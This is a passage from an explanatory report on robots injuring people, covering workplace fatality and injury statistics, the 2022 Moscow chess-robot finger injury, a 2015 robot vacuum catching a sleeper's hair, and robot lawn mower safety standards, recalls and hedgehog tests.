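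Layne mentions two more deaths of this kind. In one, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck a worker. In the other, an injection-moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot, looking for maintenance tools. The light-sensor death resembles the police official's account of the 2023 death in Goseong.

Workers have understandable reasons for leaving the power on even when they aren't testing a sensor. Clearing a jam may take ten seconds, while locking out the robot takes several minutes. US rules exempt some minor, routine tasks from lockout if the employer provides other effective protection. If a line jams twenty times a shift, it may be better to prevent some of the jams or redesign the line so that workers can reach them from outside.

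### What the injury counts contain

Researchers have counted robot injuries in several countries, and most found that people get hurt when they approach a robot to deal with something unusual. But the researchers relied on short written descriptions, which rarely cover sensors or software.

Layne searched a US database of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read the descriptions, and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The descriptions gave the type of maintenance for 17 of these deaths, and 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, which is at least 29% of all the deaths.

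The true share of cases involving maintenance is probably higher, since Layne could count only what the records mentioned. Maintenance appeared in 42% of the cases in the first half of the period and 73% in the second half, when the database allowed longer descriptions. The total is uncertain too. EHS Today reported that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related workplace deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne counted over a longer period. US injury records had no separate code for robots, so the total depends on which machines the researchers counted and which words they searched for.

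Non-fatal injuries follow a different pattern from fatal ones. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a state insurer that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Three reviewers independently read each of 2,399 possible cases and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related, the largest collection of robot injury claims so far. In about 85% of these, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Software assigned each claim an event type based on its description.

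| Type of event | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An object or machine struck the worker | 301 | 28% |
| The worker strained something, for example by lifting | 180 | 17% |
| The worker bumped into an object or machine | 165 | 15% |
| A machine or object caught or squeezed the worker | 144 | 13% |
| The worker fell, slipped or tripped | 114 | 11% |
| Other | 172 | 16% |

Many of these claims have nothing to do with what a robot can sense. In this study, a back strain from lifting a part onto a robot's table counts as a robot-related injury. In 202 claims (19%), the robot had no power, so it could not have mistaken a person for an object. The two types of event that best fit a robot striking or gripping someone make up 41% of the claims, but they also include tools and parts falling on people.

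The number of claims fell by 51% over the two decades, which Suresh and colleagues suggest may partly reflect better safety standards. The fall is hard to interpret because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the employers and so could not calculate injury rates.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined the reports that US employers must send to OSHA after severe injuries, and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

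Because of the amputations, Sanders and colleagues recommended guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. For traditional industrial robots, Layne advised keeping people out of the guarded area and locking out the power during non-routine work. These recommendations suit different jobs, since lockout can protect a mechanic inside the fence but not someone who passes parts to a running robot all day.

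South Korean records give the most detail about what people were doing when accidents happened. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, mostly during abnormal tasks such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the machine. As in the official figures for 2011 to 2020, the robot caught or crushed the person in about half of the accidents.

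Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the accidents (64%) to unsafe behaviour, and 148 of those to people entering dangerous places. This describes fairly where the workers were but explains little about why the robot was able to move. Another 13 fell under "random operation by others". The Ottogi SF death would presumably belong in that category, since a colleague restarted the robot, but the label does not show that a padlock would have prevented the death.

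A smaller Finnish study, summarised in *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), fits the same pattern. It covered 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. In most of the accidents involving robots, the worker was inside the robot's working area when it made a movement the worker did not expect.

### How many of these could be misperception

None of the studies reports a category for injuries in which a robot mistook a person for an object, so the share of such injuries is unknown. If one occurred in Ohio, it would appear as a worker struck or caught by a machine, alongside cases in which the robot had no sensors.

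The South Korean study comes closest to giving an upper limit on the share of accidents in which a robot misclassified a person. It attributes 35 of the 369 accidents, or 9%, to incorrect operation, a category that covers both worker mistakes and robot malfunctions. An accident caused by misclassification might belong there, but an investigator could just as easily have recorded it as a person entering a dangerous place, so the true share could be above or below 9%.

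Ohio's claim descriptions are one to three sentences long, so they are unlikely to contain the sensor records that could prove misperception. In 55% of cases, they were too brief for the reviewers to tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33%, whether it had power. Schoonover and colleagues similarly complained in 2019 that US injury data lacked detail on how robot incidents happened.

The studies indicate that most of the deaths and severe injuries they describe can be explained without misperception. Robots without person detection have been crushing people since 1979, often during the same few tasks, and lockout would have prevented many of these accidents regardless of what the robot could sense. The evidence is weaker for newer machines. The US deaths run only to 2017, the South Korean accidents to 2019, the Ohio claims to 2020 and the severe-injury reports to 2022, and Layne judged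 that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. Probably few of the robots in these records used neural networks to decide what to pick up, so the counts can't show how often robots that do will misidentify a person.

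## The chess robot that broke a boy's finger in Moscow, 2022

A camera recorded the accident at the Moscow Chess Open on 19 July 2022, which is unusual because injury records seldom show what a robot was doing when it hurt someone. The Telegram news channel Baza published the video two days after the accident. A robotic arm was playing on three boards at once, and one of its opponents was a seven-year-old boy named Christopher, whom Baza ranked among Moscow's 30 best players up to the age of nine. The arm took one of his pieces, he made his next move immediately, and the arm trapped his finger.

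McGourty gives the clearest account of the move in *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*. The robot had removed a piece from d1, a square at the edge of the board, and the boy recaptured on that square before the robot had put its own piece there.

Freeing the boy's finger took about 15 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2022). AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) reports that four adults struggled to release him. Mein-MMO's *Chess robot breaks 7-year-old boy's finger*, a machine-translated article, adds that the operators fumbled with a control pad without success. The boy played again the next day and finished the tournament in a cast, while volunteers helped record his moves.

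*Robot squeezes finger* (2022), an article on the chess news site ChessTech, called the report of a fracture false and said the robot had squeezed the finger, but gave no evidence. Baza reported a fracture and scratches, and the head of the Moscow Chess Federation said the finger was broken. A fracture is therefore more likely, although nobody has published a medical record.

### What the officials said

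The federation's president, Sergey Lazarev, told the state news agency TASS that the federation had rented the robot, which specialists had exhibited in many places. *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger* (Bolding, 2022) quotes him as adding, "Apparently, the operators overlooked it." He said the boy had hurried when he should have given the robot time to answer, and that the federation had "nothing to do with the robot". The Washington Times paraphrased his remark about the operators to mean that they had overlooked safety flaws, but Lazarev may have meant only that they were not watching closely enough.

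Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, put more of the blame on the child. In The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022), he said there are safety rules and the boy probably broke them when he was running short of time on the clock. He also said this was the first incident in the robot's 15 years of playing against people.

In a Newsweek article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Chess robot goes rogue, breaks seven-year-old player's finger* (2022), Smagin calls the robot "absolutely safe" and the accident a coincidence. He then says that children apparently need to be warned and that the robot may need an additional protection system, though an absolutely safe robot would need neither.

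The 15 years without an injury are weaker evidence of safety than they sound. Smagin was speaking from memory, and he did not say how many of the robot's opponents had been children or how often anyone had reached under the arm. The record also leaves out near misses, and the robot had at least one.

Neither Konstantin Kosteniuk, who built the robot, nor its operators appear to have explained the accident publicly. Lazarev told TASS that the boy's parents wanted to contact the public prosecutor's office, according to Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy's Finger*. He also said the operators would have to think about strengthening the protection. No charge, court ruling or technical inquiry is known to have followed, so any explanation has to rely on the video, earlier descriptions of the robot and how such machines generally work.

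### How a chess robot knows the board

A chess robot has to detect which piece is on which square. Some robots use cameras. Heise describes one of these, the SenseRobot, a consumer device from the Hong Kong company SenseTime that waits for the player to confirm each move with a button. Others use sensors under the squares, which work in any light.

Reshkov, Kmecl and colleagues (2025), in *Robotska sodelovalna aplikacija za igranje šaha*, describe a robot of the second kind at the University of Ljubljana. Each piece contains a magnetic tag that identifies its type and colour. When the player presses the chess clock, the program works out the move both from the latest change the board detected and by comparing the positions before and after. It sends the move to a chess program, which calculates a reply. The arm can find the relevant squares because the engineers have given it the board's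 exact position. The arm then presses the clock to end its turn.

This equipment is all task sensing. A hand carries no tag, so the board cannot report one.

Kosteniuk's robot seems to have worked in much the same way. The Moscow Times' *Dvorkovich, Chess Robot Go 1-1* reported that Kosteniuk, a former Air Force engineer and the father of women's world champion Alexandra Kosteniuk, built the arm in 2006. New Atlas' *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in blitz match* reported in 2010 that the robot had no optical device and followed the game through sensors in the pieces. Its hand had three prongs that opened and closed.

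Two games from 2010 show how much the robot relied on pieces being where its program expected them. In one, somebody had set up the robot's king and queen on each other's squares. The robot played on without correcting them and soon lost the queen. In the other, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik put a pawn halfway between two squares. The robot froze for a while, according to Chess in Translation's *Kramnik and the robot* (2010).

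The near miss happened in the same game, when the arm paused and Kramnik held out his hand to offer a draw. The arm started moving again, and he had to pull his hand back quickly. His hand was over or near the board, as the boy's was twelve years later, and the robot had no known way to detect it.

### What the gripper was doing

A person can capture a piece in one quick movement. A robot with one gripper usually needs several steps:

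1. The arm goes to the piece it is taking, grips it, lifts it and drops it beside the board.
2. It goes to its own capturing piece, closes the gripper on it and lifts it.
3. It carries this piece to the empty square, lowers it and opens the gripper.
4. It presses the clock.

After the first step, a good player can already see which piece is about to arrive and how to recapture it. McGourty's account implies that the boy did this before the arm had finished its work on his board.

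Reporters have given two main explanations for the injury. One is that the gripper closed on the boy's finger as it would on a chess piece. The other is that the arm pressed down on his hand while finishing its move. Both are consistent with the steps above. News reports also suggest that the robot may have begun to respond to the boy's new move.

| What the arm was doing | What the gripper would do | Who describes something similar |
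|---|---|---|
| Fetching its own piece | Close on whatever is at that square | Smagin, who said it was apparently trying to pick up another piece |
| Putting its piece on d1 | Come down holding a piece, then open | McGourty, who said it still had to place its piece |
| Responding to the boy's move | Close on the piece he had just put down | The Washington Times, which said it moved to grab the new piece |

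The last row is the least likely. To respond to the boy's move, the robot would have had to complete its capture, register the move and calculate a reply, but Bolding, McGourty and Mein-MMO all describe an arm that had not finished moving.

The other two are harder to choose between. In *7-Year-Old's Finger Broken By Chess-playing Robot*, Levin says the video shows the arm lowering onto the boy's hand, which fits either. AP says the robot grabbed his finger, and Assembly's *How to conduct a robot risk assessment* says its two-finger gripper closed on it. New Atlas counted three prongs in 2010, so either the hand had changed since then or one description is wrong. The long struggle to free the boy also suggests closed jaws, but an arm that stopped with his finger underneath could have held it just as firmly.

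Where the finger was trapped could settle the matter. On d1, the gripper should have been opening, so a squeeze between the jaws would be hard to explain. But a player who recaptures normally lifts the opponent's piece off the board, and the robot's piece may still have been on its old square. If the boy reached for it there, he put his fingers where the gripper was about to close. This is not in any of the reports, but it would reconcile McGourty's account with Smagin's.

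The descriptions of the video therefore support an arm carrying out a planned capture and suggest, less firmly, that its jaws closed on the finger. They do not support the robot having examined the finger and decided it was a chess piece. InDaily (2022) wrote that the robot was "apparently mistaking the boy's finger for a chess piece", which is true only in the sense that the gripper may have treated the finger as a workpiece. Bolding suggested that the robot might have misread the situation, but that would require a sensor that could read it, and no source documents any sensing of hands in 2010 or 2022.

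The robot may still have had a usable warning. If the boy had already put his piece on d1, a sensing board could have detected it on the square the program had just emptied. A program that checked for such changes during its own move could have stopped the arm. If it read the board only between moves, as would be natural in a turn-based game, the signal would have come too late.

Robots can play board games with much better protection for their opponents. *HARMONIOUS* (2023) describes a control system for humanoid robots and its use in Bubbles, a children's game in which the first player to put a hand on the right card wins the round. According to the paper, the human player often cheated by pushing the robot away or covering part of the table with his hands. The robot combined a camera, proximity sensors and touch sensors, and treated whatever they detected as obstacles that limited where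 its arms could go. It finished the game without endangering him. The demonstration was not a safety certification, but it shows that a robot can play a fast game without requiring its opponent to wait.

### Whether the boy was at fault

Smagin had a point about the rules, since a chess player is supposed to let the opponent finish a move before replying, and the boy apparently did not. If he had waited for the robot to press the clock, its arm would presumably have moved away from his board.

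The penalty for breaking a rule of chess should be a lost move or lost time, not a broken finger. Machine designers have to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, defines this as use that the designer did not intend but can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The designer should first try to remove the hazard, then add guards or protective sensing, and rely on warnings only for the danger that remains.

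The boy's mistake was easy to predict. Recapturing is one of the most common replies in chess, and players with little time left do it almost without thinking. Children are also less likely than adults to remember a safety rule in the middle of a game. The operators had reason to expect a child at the board, because the robot had played a seven-year-old girl, Arina Shtypel, in 2010.

Even strong adult players reacted to chess robots by reflex. Mukhamedov (2012), in *Chesska defends World Champion title for Robot Chess*, describes six games between the grandmaster Alexander Grischuk and an arm made by the German company KUKA. Grischuk jerked back every time the arm moved close to him, and the commentary and loud music did not help. Kosteniuk, who had built another robot that played at the same event, had another chance to see how people behaved near a fast arm.

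DGUV, the German association of accident insurers, describes the same kind of behaviour in its factory guidance. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) tells designers to expect people to reach into the work area "intentionally or unintentionally, e.g. reflexively". It also asks for instructions that operators can understand and apply. InDaily noted that it was unclear whether the boy had received any safety instructions, and Smagin's remark that children need to be warned suggests that warnings were not routine.

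Blaming only Kosteniuk would also be too simple. He may have intended the robot for adults, or for children with someone ready to intervene. The operators ran it, and the federation rented it for a tournament with young players, so Lazarev's statement that the federation had nothing to do with the robot is unconvincing. A designer can reduce the number of precautions the organisers have to take, but the organisers still decide who plays against the robot.

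A light curtain along the player's side of each board could have prevented the accident by stopping the arm whenever a hand crossed the curtain during the robot's move. The confirmation button on the SenseRobot and the clock in Ljubljana offer less protection, because they signal the robot to start its move but don't stop it if the player reaches back in too early.

DGUV also requires a way for a trapped person to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. An ordinary emergency stop may not be enough, since stopping an arm usually locks its joints and can leave the gripper closed. This might explain why nothing visibly changed when the operators used the control pad, but nobody has said which controls they used or what those controls did.

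### How hard a robot may press on a hand

When contact between a robot and a person is likely, designers can reduce the harm by limiting the robot's force. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, part of the main safety standard for industrial robots, now includes them.

Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots explains the specification's two kinds of contact in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. Quasi-static contact is like clamping, as when a hand is trapped against a table. Transient contact is a bump, after which the person can move away. People can tolerate more force in a bump, so the limits are lower for clamping, which is what happened to the boy's finger in Moscow.

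For clamping, the force limit for hands and fingers is 140 newtons (N), about the weight of 14 kilograms. The pressure must also stay below a limit that depends on the part of the hand. Reshkov and colleagues used the limit for the back of the dominant hand, 200 N per square centimetre. The forefinger limits are somewhat higher, up to 300 N per square centimetre at the fingertip pad. DGUV counts exceeding either the force limit or the pressure limit as a failure.

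The pressure limit is necessary because a small contact area concentrates the force. If the force is spread evenly,

pressure = force ÷ contact area.

Suppose a gripper squeezes a finger with 60 N, less than half the permitted force. With a flat, soft pad that touches 2 square centimetres of skin, the pressure is 60 ÷ 2 = 30 N per square centimetre, far below the limit. Now suppose the gripper has narrow tips for picking up pawns, and a tip touches 5 by 3 millimetres of skin, or 0.15 square centimetres. The pressure is then 60 ÷ 0.15 = 400 N per square centimetre, which is twice the limit for the back of the hand and well above the highest limit for the forefinger. The pressure would be higher still at the edges of a real tip.

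According to Mein-MMO, people on Twitter asked why a robot that moves chess pieces should be strong enough to break a finger. Gripping a piece does not take much force. A heavy chess piece of 100 grams weighs about 1 N. If the jaws are vertical and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, each jaw has to press with about 1.7 N to hold it. Tripling that to allow for sudden movements gives 5 N, or only 33 N per square centimetre on the same narrow tip. The arm's downward push is a separate danger because it depends on the arm's motors, weight and speed, not on the strength of the grip. Nobody has published either force for the Moscow robot.

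Reshkov and colleagues measured both kinds of contact for their own chess robot by having it strike and clamp a device that imitated a hand with a spring and a silicone disc. They repeated each measurement three times and kept the highest value.

| Gripper fingers | Force in a bump | Force when clamping | Highest pressure, per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid, pointed | 329 N | 330 N | over 1,200 N |
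| Soft, pointed | 101 N | 41 N | 614 N |
| Soft, rounded | 72 N | 64 N | 148 N |

The rigid fingers failed on both force and pressure. (The paper gives the force limit for a bump as 280 N in one place and 200 N in another, but the rigid fingers exceeded both.) The soft, pointed fingers were well within the force limits but produced three times the permitted pressure. Only the soft, rounded fingers passed. The pointed fingers could pick up pieces that stood off-centre, so a designer who judged the gripper only by how well it handled chess pieces might well have kept them.

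Robotiq reports that in its own tests, its Hand-E gripper stays below 140 N on a simulated hand, even at maximum speed and force. The company warns that this applies only to the standard fingers and that a different fingertip or a sharp edge could change the result. It also notes that the force limits are in an informative annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, so they are guidance and not strict requirements.

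These limits probably did not apply to Kosteniuk's robot. ISO (2016) covers only industrial robots and excludes applications designed before its publication, though it states that the principles can be useful elsewhere. Russia's version, Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 60.1.2.3-2021* (2021), also covers industrial robots and took effect on 1 November 2021, less than nine months before the accident. An exhibition robot from 2006 fell outside the scope of both, but its builder or operators could still have used the method to test it.

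### Why the limits may not protect a child

The limits describe when contact starts to hurt, not when bones break. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* explains that they come largely from a research project in which volunteers reported when pressure became painful. A fracture therefore suggests that the load on the boy's finger was well above the limits. This is uncertain because bending can break a finger with less force than squeezing, and some of the bending may have happened as he and the adults pulled.

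The volunteers were healthy adults. ISO/TS 15066 gives its limits as exact figures, but most of them are preliminary, according to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

ISO's draft report on mechanical limits for physical contacts (2025), which covers machinery in general, proposed much lower limits. It would allow a clamping force of 22 N regardless of how often contact happened, or 43 N if it happened to the same person no more than once a day. The 60 N grip in the example would exceed both limits, even though it meets the force limit for industrial robots. The draft also focuses on adults. ISO has not published a final version, and by February 2026 it had sent the draft back to the committee.

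A child's finger is thinner than an adult's, so the same gripper may touch less of it and produce a higher pressure. Researchers can't easily measure children's pain thresholds, because they would have to hurt children to do so. Until there are limits for children, it is safer for a chess exhibition to keep the arm still while a child's hand is over the board.

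## Home robots that treat a body as dirt or grass

Unlike a packing arm or a chess robot, which goes to one particular object, robot vacuums and lawn mowers work on whatever is underneath them. A vacuum can therefore suck in a person's hair, and a mower can cut a foot, if nothing makes the machine stop or turn away.

### The robot vacuum in Changwon, 2015

Early in 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, took a nap on the floor while her robot vacuum was cleaning. She woke in pain because it was pulling in her hair. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) calls her Mrs. Ryu and quotes her telling the South Korean broadcaster MBC, "I looked for the power switch, but the machine kept running." She phoned emergency services from the floor, and four firefighters came. One of them told MBC that so much hair had gone into the vacuum that they could not take it apart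 without proper equipment.

She was not seriously hurt. WTOP (2015), citing the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun via The Guardian, says she lost about ten strands of hair. The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* (2015), also citing Kyunghyang Shinmun, says the machine sucked in five centimetres of hair. CBS News dates the fire station's photograph to 3 February, but TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), a reprint from The Daily Telegraph, gives 3 January. February is more likely, because CBS News wrote that the accident happened "last week" and the other reports appeared around 9 February.

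CBS News wrote that the vacuum "mistook her hair for some filth", and Dawn wrote that the vacuum was "apparently mistaking it for dust". Neither attributed this to Ryu, the firefighters or anyone who had examined the vacuum. The Register wrote that there was no sign that the vacuum had done anything except follow its program, which fits the known facts better.

Some early reports also named the wrong manufacturer. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) called the machine a Roomba, then added a statement from Roomba's maker, iRobot, that the machine was not one of its models. None of these reports identifies the actual model, so its sensing abilities can only be inferred from how robot vacuums of that period usually worked.

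### What a robot vacuum can sense

The usual sensors on a robot vacuum all help steer it around the home, according to an undated article for a general audience by Nam Taek-ju, an engineer at South Korea's industry ministry. The vacuum detects walls and furniture by bumping into them, using light or ultrasound, or combining these methods. Other sensors detect a drop, such as the top of a staircase, or a wheel that has lost its footing, and help the machine drive straight.

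Some vacuums also have a dust sensor, typically inside the air intake, that detects passing particles so the machine can spend longer on a dirty patch. Such a sensor could detect hair only after it had entered the intake.

A robot vacuum's suction, and its brush if it has one, run continuously while it drives around, normally without any check on whether to pick something up. Ryu's hair presumably lay on the floor some way out from her head. Loose strands are too thin and low to push a bumper and are hard for optical or ultrasonic sensors to detect, so the vacuum could have reached her hair without registering an obstacle. Her head might have made it turn away, but the intake reached the ends of her hair first.

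Such a machine cannot distinguish hair on a head from hair on a floor, and it could detect the scalp only as resistance. A brush motor draws more current when something holds the brush back, and many machines switch off when the current exceeds a set limit. TimesLIVE reported that Ryu's vacuum stopped about a minute after it caught her hair, and such a limit may be why. But engineers usually choose the limit to protect the motor from rug fringes and cables, and a motor can withstand a pull that hurts a person.

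iRobot told McGrath (2015) that Roombas switch off their cleaning system when they are not on the ground. That would not have helped Ryu, whose vacuum could catch her hair and stay on the floor. A lower limit on the brush motor, a brush that released its load when it jammed, or a large off switch would have been more useful. Telling owners not to nap near the machine is a weak safeguard in South Korea, where, as CBS News points out, many people rest and sleep on the floor.

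### How a robot mower works

A robot lawn mower has blades instead of a vacuum's brush, so it needs better safeguards. The sensing it uses for mowing mainly detects where the lawn ends. On older models, the owner lays a wire around the edge that carries a signal from the charging station. The mower detects the signal and turns back at the wire. Satellite-guided mowers instead compare their position with a stored map. Neither method checks whether there is grass or a person's foot on the ground ahead.

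Protective sensing is separate. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), the international safety standard for these mowers, covers four sensors:

- A lift sensor responds when someone picks the mower up, or when something underneath raises it.
- A tilt sensor responds when the mower leans too far.
- An obstruction sensor responds when the mower runs into something.
- A rollover sensor prevents an upside-down mower from starting.

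The obstruction sensor on a robot mower is often a switch behind a movable outer shell. Other mowers measure the current in the wheel motors, which rises when the wheels push against something that won't move. Both methods require contact. The shell also guards the blades by extending beyond them, so a foot should hit the shell first.

The blades come in two main types. Pivoting blades are hinged and fold back into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass. Fixed blades are rigid and need a more powerful motor.

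### Injuries and recalls

Detailed reports of robot mowers injuring people are hard to find. Searches found no investigation or medical case report of a robot mower cutting a child's hand or foot. Koskimäki (2026) studied ten children who had surgery for lawn-mower injuries at a Finnish hospital between 2009 and 2023. Their median age was four, and seven needed amputations. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the ten accidents, and no robot mower appears in the study's summary. Ten cases at one hospital are too few to establish that robot mowers are safe.

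On 25 April 2008, the US consumer-safety regulator announced a recall of about 530 LawnBott mowers, models LB2000, LB2100, LB3000 and LB3200 (CPSC, 2008). Their blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower, and a gap at the side was large enough for a foot to get past the shield. The regulator knew of one minor cut. Better object recognition would not have fixed either fault, because the first was a missing or inadequate response to a person lifting the mower and the second was a defect in the guard.

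*Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower*, a later recall notice from the UK product-safety regulator OPSS, covers certain HRM1000, HRM1500, HRM2500 and HRM4000 models, including "Live" versions. After repeated collisions, the obstruction sensor's mounting shaft could stick, and the mower could then fail to detect obstacles. OPSS rated the risk as serious, particularly for "vulnerable people in the work area", but the notice reports no injuries. France also raised an alert about the same range, numbered as a 2024 case. Certifico's copy of the European Union's recall list includes the alert and gives the risk as cuts.

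The Honda fault shows a weakness in detecting obstacles by touch. Each bump against a tree or garden chair wears the part that is supposed to protect a child. Once the shaft sticks, the mower behaves as if the lawn were clear, although it hasn't classified anything as grass.

### Tests with artificial feet

The mower standards require a machine to keep its blades away from an artificial foot, not to recognise a child. Testers can check the blade requirement without knowing how the mower senses its surroundings.

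IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020) sets out three foot tests. For the adult foot and the standing child's foot, the mower stays still on a hard, flat surface. Testers push the artificial foot towards the blades from all around the shell, tilting the foot up to 15 degrees. They stop when the push reaches 20 newtons (about the weight of two kilograms), the shell moves or lifts, or the foot reaches the path of the blades, in which case the mower fails. These tests check the guard and don't involve the mower's sensors.

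The third test represents a kneeling child, whose feet lie behind them with the toes on the ground. It takes place with the mower running:

1. The mower drives by itself on a test surface of coconut matting, with its blades turning, and needs enough room to reach full speed.
2. Testers place the foot in its path, with the toes pointing towards the mower, and keep the foot from sliding as far as possible.
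3. They leave it there until the mower has moved away, 20 seconds have passed, or the mower has stopped and needs a manual reset.
4. They repeat this in up to ten positions.

The mower passes if its turning blades never touch the foot. It may bump into the foot, and the standard does not forbid it from driving onto the foot once the blades have stopped.

CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, added the test for a standing child's foot in January 2018. It also required a sign on mowers in public areas telling people to keep away and supervise children (*Safety of household and similar appliances*, 2018). It added the test for a kneeling child in January 2020 and gave countries until September 2022 to withdraw conflicting standards (*Safety of household and similar appliances*, 2020).

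In 2018, the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest tried eight mowers with artificial feet and fingers. According to The Star (2018), all eight registered a standing child as an obstacle, but two failed to stop for a crawling child and drove over the artificial feet. At the time, the European standard did not require a test for a crawling child.

Stiftung Warentest kept finding problems after the kneeling test was introduced. Three mowers it tested in 2022 would have earned a "good" for mowing alone, but the testers criticised their safety around children and small animals (Jungfer 2022, *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»*). In 2024, seven of eight mowers passed the European test for children's feet, but the organisation also applied its own stricter test and marked down all eight (Jungfer 2024, *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"*).

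Ten positions is also a small number of trials. If a mower's blades reached the foot at random in one trial out of ten, it would still have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of getting through all ten without a failure. The test probably catches faulty mowers more often than this suggests, because many failures depend on the shape of the shell and would recur every time. But a single pass in each position is weak evidence about a mower whose sensors work only most of the time.

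### The hedgehog experiments

The most detailed public tests of how robot mowers respond to a body used dead hedgehogs. For *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021), researchers obtained 70 hedgehogs that had died at Danish wildlife rescue centres. They sorted them into four weight classes, from juveniles under 200 grams to adults of about a kilogram, and tested 18 mower models with them in 2020.

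Each mower drove at one animal from each weight class in three positions: lying with its back to the mower, lying with its belly to the mower, and standing facing it. In most tests, the mower started three metres away so that it could reach full speed with its blades turning. Each mower did 12 tests, for a total of 216.

| What the mower did | Tests |
|---|---|
| Turned away before touching the hedgehog | 0 |
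| Nudged or flipped the hedgehog, then turned away | 107 |
| Drove onto the hedgehog without breaking its skin | 28 |
| Drove onto the hedgehog and cut it | 45 |
| Drove over a small juvenile, which fitted under the blades | 36 |

Every mower that detected a hedgehog had to touch it first, including the four with ultrasonic sensors and the one listed as having camera vision. That last mower cut the hedgehog in 3 of its 11 tests that counted towards the injury rates. No mower detected a juvenile under 200 grams. The cuts ranged from small punctures to severed legs and disembowelment, and one animal was partly decapitated.

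Results varied widely between models. The Honda Miimo HRM 3000 cut a hedgehog in eight of nine counted tests, and the Gardena Sileno Life in none of ten. When juveniles that fitted under the blades are excluded, mowers with fixed blades cut the animal in 54% of tests and those with pivoting blades in 14%.

Rasmussen and colleagues concluded that mowers were safer with pivoting blades, front-wheel drive and a skid plate, which shields the blades from hard objects. Their statistics are weaker than they look because they treated about ten tests of the same mower as independent evidence. Only five models had fixed blades, and those may have shared other faults.

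A follow-up study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023), tested 19 models. It allowed for differences between individual mowers and found no clear effect from any technical feature. Only two of the models had fixed blades, so the study could easily have missed an effect of blade type. Husqvarna and STIHL, which make mowers, supplied some for the tests, most of which took place at Husqvarna's headquarters.

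One mower turned away before touching a hedgehog, but it drove onto the animal when the researchers repeated the test. They suspected that the mower had first turned because of something larger in the background, such as their camera. A single successful avoidance in a demonstration can be a coincidence.

The animal's height predicted injury better than its weight or girth. The risk rose with height up to about seven centimetres, then fell. A likely explanation is that the blades pass over a low animal and a tall one pushes against the shell, while an animal of medium height can fit under the shell and still reach the blades.

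Rasmussen and colleagues proposed a standard test with artificial hedgehogs in two sizes, one seven centimetres high and the other at least ten. Mowers would be tested 60 times with each size, 20 times in each of three positions. A mower would fail if it cut a dummy even once, and could be labelled safe only if it never drove onto one. A mower that fails one trial in ten would have about a 0.2% chance of completing 60 trials without a cut. Under this proposal, mowers would face more trials for hedgehogs than the ten positions now tested for a kneeling child.

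### From a hedgehog to a child's hand

These mowers detected a body by touching it, and this is the finding that carries over best to people. A bump switch or a wheel motor works the same way whether it meets a hedgehog or a child, and the results of the 2018 tests with artificial feet are consistent with this.

The injury rates for hedgehogs don't apply to children. A hedgehog can roll or slide when a mower nudges it, whereas a kneeling child's weight holds their foot in place. The mower is more likely to detect the foot because it presses harder on the shell, but the mower can't push it out of the way. A child can also pull back, or reach towards the machine out of curiosity. Spines may protect a hedgehog from a glancing cut that would open the skin of a bare foot.

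Hands may be harder to detect than feet. A toddler's hand lying flat is perhaps 2 centimetres thick, and the standard allows the surface that bumps into obstacles to be as high as 15 centimetres above the ground. In the 2023 tests, the blades were set at heights of 3.5 to 6.7 centimetres, so a flat hand might pass underneath them, as the smallest hedgehogs did. But many owners cut their grass shorter than that, and a child who raises their fingers or grips the edge of the shell loses this protection. The standard has separate tests with finger-shaped probes, but the kneeling-child test, in which the mower drives at full speed, uses only a foot.

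No experiment has measured how often a mower would cut a child's hand, and the rate can't be estimated from the hedgehog results. Those results are still a good reason to keep children off the lawn while a mower of this kind is running, even one with ultrasonic sensors.

### Mowers with cameras

Cameras could let a mower avoid a hand or foot before touching it. Some manufacturers also use them instead of a boundary wire to find the edge of the lawn. Jungfer reported in 2024 that camera mowers from Einhell and Worx, designed to cut whatever is green, had trouble finding that edge when the border was too narrow. A camera that recognizes grass well could still miss a small foot on the lawn.

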